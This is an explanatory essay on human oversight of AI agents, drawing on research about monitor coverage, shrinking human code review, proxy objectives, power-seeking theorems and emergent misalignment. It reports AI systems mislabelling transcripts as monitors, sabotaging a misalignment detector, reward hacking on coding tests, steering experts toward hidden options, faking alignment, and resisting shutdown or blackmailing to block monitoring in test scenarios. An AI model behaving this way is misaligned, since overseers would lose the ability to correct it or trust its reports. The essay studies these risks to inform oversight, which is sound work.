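These figures cover only dedicated safety review. People probably look at some of the other 99.9999% of what agents do. An engineer who asks an agent for a program, for example, might well read it, and would probably notice if it did something completely different from what it should. But the engineer is unlikely to search the whole session for signs that the agent tried to disable a monitor.

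Fifty transcripts would be almost useless as a random sample. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contained something seriously wrong. The chance that a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.5%.

People would take almost four years, on average, to find the first bad transcript. Meanwhile, agents would produce another 5,000 to 10,000 every week.

A good monitor changes this. If it flagged 90% of the bad transcripts, between 4,500 and 9,000 of the 100,000 weekly flags would be bad. People who checked 50 flags at random each week would find about two to five bad ones and soon know that something was wrong. Human review of a tiny share of transcripts is therefore not a failure in itself, as long as the monitor works. People who read 50 well-chosen transcripts will learn far more than people who read 50,000 random ones and are too tired to notice problems.

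But the process now depends almost entirely on the filter. In this example, it would miss another 500 to 1,000 bad transcripts a week. If these were all of a kind that the monitor didn't recognise, people would never learn that this kind of behaviour existed, however carefully they read their 50.

It is hard to say how well the filters work. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting bad behaviour in real agent sessions, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who read what the monitors flag. Anthropic says that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. A later stage might discard a transcript that a monitor was right to flag, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. OpenAI monitors its leading models in most but not all settings, and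 Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring.

Some failures stay hidden for a long time. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, concerns incidents in which the company's models went astray during evaluations. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's inference and may be unfair, because Anthropic's monitors may not have covered these evaluations. But the company had the transcripts and apparently needed an outside reason to review them.

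### Approval without understanding

Even when a transcript, program or proposal reaches a person, they might not understand it well enough to judge it. Engineers met this problem in chemical plants and cockpits long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can make the human part of a job harder.

Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. People also lose skills they do not use, so an operator who has to take over may be out of practice when an unusual situation requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which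 a later generation would never acquire.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. No amount of practice would let that person follow them in real time, so they can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge writes. She argues that if people must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Amdahl's law shows how much speed a company would lose this way if its agents work ten times as fast as its staff.

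The comparison with a chemical plant is imperfect because an operator may have only seconds to react, while a researcher can set an agent's code aside for a day. But fading skills are a problem in both jobs, and there is some experimental evidence of this in programming.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without AI help. As Bodkin and colleagues report, AI use impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it. On average, the developers who used AI weren't significantly faster.

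This result is worrying because reviewers need to read code and find errors. But the participants in the experiment were learning something new. A researcher with ten years' experience who delegates familiar work may lose much less skill, at least for a while. The finding matters more for new staff, who might never write enough code themselves to become good reviewers. Bainbridge had a similar fear about the second generation of plant operators.

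Experience may not be enough to keep people from relying too much on automated aids. The Transmitter, a publication about neuroscience, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked possible cancers. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result makes it harder to assume that experts can use the helpful parts of an aid's output and ignore the rest.

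Some people at the leading companies say they no longer read much of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These people are not a representative sample, and some may be exaggerating, though they have little reason to make themselves look less in control than they are.

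When people approve a decision instead of a program, they may also depend on the agent for their view of the options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in 2026, experts made judgement calls about research with help from AI agents. The experimenters had secretly assigned each agent an option to favour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the experts chose that option 86% of the time.

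How alarming this is depends on what people would have chosen without the agent. If they would have split evenly between two options, the agent must have persuaded nearly three quarters of those who would have picked the option it didn't favour. If most would have chosen the favoured option anyway, the agent had much less influence. Following advice is also often sensible. Economists have long known that managers tend to approve what better-informed subordinates propose, and a manager who overruled every proposal would not be doing a better job. But the same habit leaves people exposed when the adviser has an aim they don't know about.

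Pistillo and colleagues want companies to measure this directly by giving decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. Until companies do so, a rule that a person must authorise every large training run guarantees that somebody signs, but not that they would have noticed a reason to refuse.

### More code than people can review

The largest dataset on how people cope with AI-written code comes from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer got merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the code.

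The company reached its target after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

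The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without any comment stayed at around 50%. A silent approval does not prove that the reviewer failed to understand the change, since some changes are fine as they are. But nothing suggests that the code had improved enough to make half of the old comments unnecessary.

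These percentages are slightly misleading about what people did, because the number of pull requests grew so much. The number that received a human comment must have risen by about two thirds, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore gave about as much careful attention as before, but had far more code to spread it over. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

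Bodkin and colleagues found something similar in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026 in more than 2,000 code repositories. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use, which is a minimum because many people use AI without leaving any. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The gap may therefore come more from a few very active contributors than from how people treat AI-written code.

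The rate of reviewer comments changed more clearly. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI, and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. Over the same period, however, the typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. These figures, like those of He and colleagues, could therefore be explained by reviewers doing about as much as before while the amount of code grew.

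Accounts that submitted at least 300 merged pull requests in one quarter, usually with the help of automation, received much less review. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests at the lowest point, compared with around half in early 2024. When Bodkin and colleagues counted only repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%. These accounts are probably the best guide to what happens when one person directs many agents, though Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume and did not check whether the accounts used AI.

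Neither study looked inside a leading AI company. Open-source projects rely partly on volunteers, and a firm that makes business software has less reason than Anthropic to worry about sabotage by its own tools. But leading AI companies have more agents and face more pressure to move quickly. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which companies adopt AI. He places Anthropic on the third, where AI systems review the work automatically and people intervene only for exceptions. At the fourth, which he says Anthropic is moving towards, Claude itself starts most of the agents.

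The company He and colleagues studied set a target for output and gave people tools to meet it. Human reviewers could not keep up, and AI took on the reviewing they could not do. This does not seem to have required any decision to replace them. An AI company could hand over much of its review in the same way, without anyone having argued that this would be safe.

### What AI reviewers catch

This would matter much less if the AI reviewers were good enough, and quality at the software company did not obviously decline. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly as AI took over more of the reviewing. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These numbers should have got worse if reviewers had suddenly begun to approve a lot of broken code.

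These measures are rather crude, though. They would not detect a change that works today but makes the program harder to maintain, or a security hole that nobody has found. They would also not detect the kind of fault that matters most in this argument. If an agent subtly biased the next model's training data, the code might run perfectly and nobody would have reason to reverse the change.

Direct comparisons between human and AI reviewers come mostly from science. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that the human panel made. Two AI reviewers also raised the same criticism of the same point about 21% of the time, compared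 with roughly 3% for two people. A company that adds a second AI reviewer to the first will therefore probably gain less than it would by adding a person.

Opinions were more divided in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave authors and reviewers an additional review written by AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. About half thought the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Among authors, 34% agreed that it had raised important points that people had missed, and 38% disagreed. Authors are not neutral about criticism of their own papers, so the *Nature* comparison is better evidence on whether the points were correct.

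In both of these cases, people and AI systems read the same papers, but in Anthropic's safety monitoring, people see only what AI systems have selected for them. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of serious faults, a person misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both examine everything, only 2% of the faults get past both. If the person sees only what the AI has flagged, 28% get through, 14 times as many, because the AI never flags 10% and the person wrongly dismisses a fifth of the remaining 90%.

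The real difference could be smaller, because people and AI systems may make some of the same mistakes. The estimate also assumes that the person could examine everything, which the volume of work prevents. A filter that lets through 28% is far better than a person who reads one transcript in a million at random. So the strongest evidence for AI review supports adding it to human review, but the pressure of speed and volume pushes companies to replace human review with it.

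An AI reviewer that pursued its own aims would be a more serious problem than one that merely made mistakes. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models acting as agents sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and don't show how often a monitor would do this in ordinary use. But labelling transcripts is a monitor's main job, and people who rely on its labels would find it very hard to notice if some were deliberately wrong.

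## How can an objective do harm that nobody intends?

An AI system can do unintended damage by pursuing exactly the objective people gave it, if that objective leaves out something they care about. This can happen even when the system's code has no bugs.

### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the most impressive learning machines played checkers. He imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically at maximum output. A huge stock of unsellable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also feared that a machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points, if the rules of the game did not match the country's aims. He compared such machines with the magic in old stories,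 like the broom that fetches water until the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns.

Wiener warned that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People who regularly check what a machine has done can manage with a much cruder objective. So the less people check what AI agents do, the better the agents' objectives have to be.

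Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. The variables are features of the world, such as the number of bottles in a warehouse. Russell says the system will often push the other variables to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. The blog post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes his remark but notes that it is not obviously true. A system that drives its k variables to unusual values will probably push others to unusual values too, but one that only has to reach ordinary values might leave the rest alone.

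### Ten units of effort

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model in which Russell's claim holds because everything people care about draws on the same limited resources. True value depends on several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The AI system maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, one attribute can eventually rise only if another falls.

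Suppose a coding agent has ten units of effort to divide between the speed, accuracy and security of a program, and the true value of the program is

√speed + √accuracy + √security.

The square roots mean that the first unit of effort on an attribute helps more than the fifth. The best possible split is therefore even, with 3.33 units each, which gives a true value of 5.48. The company can easily time a program and test its answers, but security is hard to measure, so its proxy is only √speed + √accuracy. At the even split, the proxy is 3.65. The agent can raise it to 4.47 by moving all the effort out of security, leaving 5 units each for speed and accuracy. The company sees a 22% improvement, but the true value has fallen by 18%, from 5.48 to 4.47.

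The harm may not show at first. If the company had started with far too much effort on security, the agent's changes would have looked like this:

| Speed | Accuracy | Security | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

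True value rises at first because the company wants speed and accuracy and had too little of both. Someone who checked during this period would have good reason to trust the proxy. Most of the harm comes at the end, when taking the last unit from security raises the proxy by 0.23 and lowers true value by 0.77.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. As long as any security is left, the agent can raise the proxy by trading a little security for speed, so the process has not settled. This is true of every proxy that omits an attribute, however carefully the designers weigh the ones they include.

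The minimum might be tolerable, though. In the example, security cannot fall below zero, so true value cannot fall below 4.47 once the agent has finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, this requires that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The harm therefore depends on which systems the agent can change as well as on its objective. An agent that can only neglect the security of its own program does limited damage, but one that can also strip protections from the company's other systems to free up resources might do much more.

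The model makes trade-offs look more common than they are. A careful programmer often makes a program more accurate and more secure at the same time, and in such cases optimizing a proxy that measures only accuracy will improve security as well. But once the agent has made every improvement of this kind, it can raise the proxy further only by making something else worse.

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective does not mention. An agent that started from 1, 1 and 8 and had to leave security at 8 could do no harm, but it also could not make the improvement to 5.48. The designers would also need a way to protect attributes they had not thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is difficult.

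The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At 4, 4 and 2, an extra unit of security is worth more than an extra unit of speed, so the company should now add security to the proxy and take something else out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can get steady improvement this way, provided the system does not waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. The system also must not stop people from changing its objective. Companies revise the objectives of their AI systems all the time, which is a good reason to doubt that the worst case in the model will happen soon. But if agents do ten times as much work between revisions, the effect is like waiting ten times as long to correct the proxy.

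### How far people can trust a proxy

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI researchers measured this effect in language models trained to score highly on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people because repeatedly asking people to judge answers would have been expensive. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models. The gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising, which is the same pattern as in the table above.

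The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and let the small reward model pick the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the system picks the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed the formula

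R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors offset that rise. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for picking the best answer after trying only up to 1,000 answers at a time, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

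Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training examples, for instance, it will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, answers with high proxy scores will then be only half as far above the mean as they look, but a higher score will still mean a better answer.

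Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. A penalty for moving too far from the original language model made the process stop earlier, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the details of their set-up.

The experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it also leaves out proxy failures that occur when the people judging an AI system are wrong about what they want or what they see. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

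Later work has found the same pattern with newer methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that too much optimisation still makes answers worse when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model as the proxy. It also reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits this case. Correcting for the models' habit of writing longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

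How much optimisation a proxy can bear depends on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K is much smaller than log M, they could safely optimise further. If it is much larger, they risk making the answers worse.

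This is encouraging, because developers who know the limit can stop in time. But more data raises that limit only slightly. Ignoring constants, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling the logarithm of M, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The formula fits the experiments very well, but they tested single answers from a small language model. An agent that works for days can affect far more than the wording of a reply, and nobody has shown that the same formula applies to it.

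### Why not list everything?

Harm can come from what an objective leaves out, and it is hard to write one that leaves nothing out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare this with writing a contract. Contracts are routinely incomplete, because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and it takes effort to think of every situation and agree on what should happen in it. Some things are also hard to measure. A website can count its advertising revenue far more easily than it can measure the well-being of its community. And people may not realize they want something until they don't get it. Wiener's factory owner would probably not have thought to ask only for bottles that he could sell.

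*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much designers would have to tell an AI system to make its objective safe. It considers objectives that score outcomes, such as whether a disease has been cured, rather than the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because people can reward success without knowing how to achieve it, but they also leave the choice of method to the system.

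Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One has an untrained neural network for a brain and would fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. The other is superintelligent and would rearrange the world to suit whatever arbitrary objective it had, probably with terrible results for people. They prove that in settings like this, where acting at random is safe but skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective is not, a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what the designers want. The danger comes from competence, since a clumsy agent in charge of an energy grid's software would struggle even to get its code accepted.

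A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information about a person's preferences, so the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues used carry at most 300,000 bits. That is less than 40 kilobytes, about the size of a very small photograph. Language models also learn from an immense amount of text, much of it about what people want, and this could supply a lot of the missing information. But a system may know what people want without having an objective that rewards acting on that knowledge.

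Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective today's AI industry produces. This seems too strong for today's systems, because the proof concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best way to maximise a fixed objective. No current system does this, and developers can usually change an objective that turns out badly. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign, and they prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can make it both safe and useful. In the table, for example, an agent that got no further than the even split would be better for the company than a more capable one.

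In experiments by Gao and colleagues, more optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, but using a larger model made little difference. When they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores barely changed. This is some evidence against the natural expectation that more capable systems find more loopholes because they can search through more options and carry out more complicated plans. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn against extrapolating to systems that can. The behaviour of agents in real coding work is better evidence on this point than either the theorem or the experiment.

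### Why a harmless aim might lead to resistance

Besides causing harm through neglect, an imperfect objective could give a system a reason to resist the people who want to correct it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%. An agent whose only objective is to finish the task would therefore disable the switch if it could, whether the task was to cure a disease or to sort a list of names.

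The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this reasoning in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

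Minsky's machine seeks unlimited computing power, but designers trying to be helpful might also create a problem by giving an agent a small reward for having the computing power it needs to do its job. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. For example, an agent might earn 100 points for finishing a job but then have to wait 1,000 steps for the next one, which averages about 0.1 points per step. If holding on to computing power earns 5 points per step, the agent scores about fifty times as much by never finishing a job.

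Bostrom's thesis is an informal argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to prove something like it. The paper considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions.

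Suppose there are ten states in which an agent could end up permanently. One is being switched off, and the other nine are open to it as long as it stays on. If we give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other nine is worth 0.9, so an agent that is still running has more power. Being switched off is the best outcome for only one reward function in ten.

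The theorem also holds when the rewards are not drawn at random. Turner and colleagues prove that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states receive which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up outside the off state as in it. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's real score.

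The result is more modest than the paper's title might suggest. "Most" reward functions means most of the shuffled versions, all counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good objectives. The theorem about avoiding the off state concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, and it assumes that they act optimally and can see everything relevant about a finite world. Real AI systems meet none of these conditions. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

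Seeking power is not always the best choice in the model. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions. Keeping options open is also not necessarily bad for people. The same reasoning suggests that a robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, since it cannot undo that. The paper leaves open whether agents that seek power in this sense would take it from people.

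Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* adds that nobody knows whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as a loss, and that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not generally optimise their reward. The theorems are best read as showing which objectives would favour resistance, while whether training gives systems such lasting goals is an empirical question.

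### Machines without a survival instinct

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people who have such fears are confusing machines with animals. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people and other animals have a drive to survive because they evolved, but that machines, which did not evolve, will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in.

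The argument about instrumental goals is that an AI system could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. The agent in the example above disables the switch because this raises its chance of finishing the task from 81% to 90%, and it would switch itself off just as readily if that helped. LeCun is probably right that an AI system need not value its own survival for its own sake, but that does not refute the argument.

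A better objection is that the example leaves out almost everything that determines how real systems behave. The agent has to plan towards an outcome, understand that people might switch it off, be able to prevent this and see no disadvantage in doing so. A system that merely produces likely text may meet none of these conditions. Designers can also penalise interference. If the task is worth 1 point, disabling the switch gains the agent 0.09 points on average. If a monitor would catch it half the time, any penalty above 0.18 points would outweigh that gain on average.

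Penalizing interference with the switch can work, but how large the penalty must be depends on how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches only one attempt in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 9 points, nine times the value of the whole task. The penalty is also another proxy, because it punishes only the interference that the monitor detects. An agent can avoid it by leaving the switch alone or by not getting caught, and a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell which the agent has learned.

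### Small tasks and systems that accept correction

Most tasks people give AI agents are much more limited than running a factory forever. An agent that has ten minutes to fix a bug gains very little from resisting shutdown. If the chance of an interruption is one in a thousand, disabling the switch raises the agent's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so even a small penalty for doing so would outweigh the gain. The theorem about the off state gives no reason to expect resistance here, because it concerns agents that care about an unlimited future.

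An agent with a modest target won't necessarily behave modestly, because it can always try to become more certain that it has reached the target. An agent that has to make exactly 100 bottles might count them repeatedly, or take control of anything that could disturb the count. Another complication is that AI companies give agents long tasks. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and training runs can last for months.

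Short tasks also protect much less against neglect than against resistance. An agent that stops after ten minutes can still leave security at zero. If a company lets a thousand agents attempt the same task and keeps the program with the highest score, it picks the best of n answers, as Gao and colleagues did. This selection pushes the proxy to an extreme even if no agent plans beyond its own attempt.

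Developers could instead train AI systems to accept correction, including being switched off or given a different objective, a property researchers call corrigibility. Most of the argument about instrumental goals would not apply to a reliably corrigible system, even one with flawed objectives, because it would not resist correction. Wiener doubted that complete obedience and complete intelligence could go together, and wrote that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers have at least some influence over what an AI system aims for, whereas a slave has his own interests from the start.

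But developers also have to specify and measure corrigibility. For example, if they reward a model for stopping when a user tells it to, the model could pass every such test while hiding information that would have made the user want to stop it. Even a perfectly corrigible agent would keep removing security from the company's programs until somebody noticed and told it to stop.

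## Does training on a flawed objective produce a system with the wrong goals?

Several experiments have found that training a model to cheat on one kind of task can make it behave badly on very different ones. It is harder to tell whether the training gives the model a wrong goal or only bad habits. Bad habits will recur wherever something triggers them, but a model with a wrong goal will also find new ways to reach it, possibly including ways around the people who try to correct it.

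### Good objective, wrong lesson

The agent that stripped the security out of a program had a flawed objective, because its score did not measure security. But a model can also learn the wrong aim from a good objective, because it trains on a limited number of situations and several aims may earn the same score in all of them.

Hubinger and colleagues named these two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Outer alignment means the objective developers train on matches what they want. Inner alignment means the aim the model learns matches that objective. The paper was mainly about models that search through possible actions for the one that best serves some internal objective, but people now use the terms more loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the outer failure goal misspecification and the inner one goal misgeneralisation.

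The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, so it had not just broken down in an unfamiliar situation. The reward was also correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

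The training algorithm explains how this can happen. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the model's weights by

learning rate × R × ∇ log p.

Here p is the probability the model gave to the action it took, ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest, and R is the reward that followed. An agent that runs to the right and an agent that looks for the coin both get the coin in every training level. They receive the same R, so the reward provides no basis for favoring the agent the designers intended.

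The usual remedy is to add training situations in which the two aims lead to different actions. This is easy in CoinRun, because the designers can move the coin, but much harder in AI R&D. An agent that has learned to do sound research and one that has learned to satisfy its reviewers will earn the same score whenever the reviewers overlook a flaw. To separate them, developers need tasks where the two agents behave differently and somebody can detect the difference.

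Real training often has both problems at once. If a program can pass its tests by cheating, the objective is flawed. How learning to cheat affects a model's behavior in other situations is a separate question, and the most striking recent experiments examine it.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering a request for code with a program that has a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. On one set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training examples.

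The control experiments are more informative than the 20% figure. Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure answers to the same requests. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in their tests.

So the model apparently generalized from something it associated with writing insecure code for people who had not asked for it, rather than from the code itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model behaves as if it were a malicious assistant, since malice is the simplest explanation for the training examples. Malice isn't needed to explain examples in which the user asked for insecure code. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of people who sabotage others, and those people tend to be unpleasant in other ways too.

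The experiment shows that a narrow flaw in training can change a model's behaviour far outside the area of the flaw. This is not evidence that ordinary training has the same effect, because no company would deliberately train a model only on sabotaged programs.

### Cheating on tests and sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. For instance, a program might exit before any test has run, so that no test fails. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its behaviour got worse in many other ways. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was.

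The researchers also asked the model to help write code for the study. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues report such sabotage in 12% of attempts. This result is relevant to AI R&D because the model had learned to cheat on one kind of programming task and then undermined a different one, writing a tool meant to detect models like itself.

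Some of the conditions were artificial. The researchers told the model about the available tricks, either in made-up documents added to its training or in hints in the prompt. They also chose tasks with known loopholes, which developers normally try to close. A model in ordinary training would have to discover the tricks itself and might do so less often.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They took 103 coding problems and made the tests wrong, so a correct program would fail and cheating would be rewarded. They also trained models on a version of the tasks without the loopholes. To measure misalignment, they averaged ten scores, mostly from conversations in which another AI system probes the model for bad behaviour. In one of the other misalignment tests, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from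 installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would give AI trading a bigger role at the firm.

Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to, so reinforcement learning on code alone was probably not enough to cause the change. The training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each.

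Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, got weaker results in 2026 with other open models. These models learned to cheat consistently but did not consistently become misaligned in other ways. Most rates of misalignment were low, except in the test about framing a colleague. The effect seems real but far from universal, and nobody knows exactly which models are prone to it.

Developers might not notice that they are teaching a model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) studied models that first imitate another model's solutions and then go through reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat even when only 1% of the solutions they imitated involved cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

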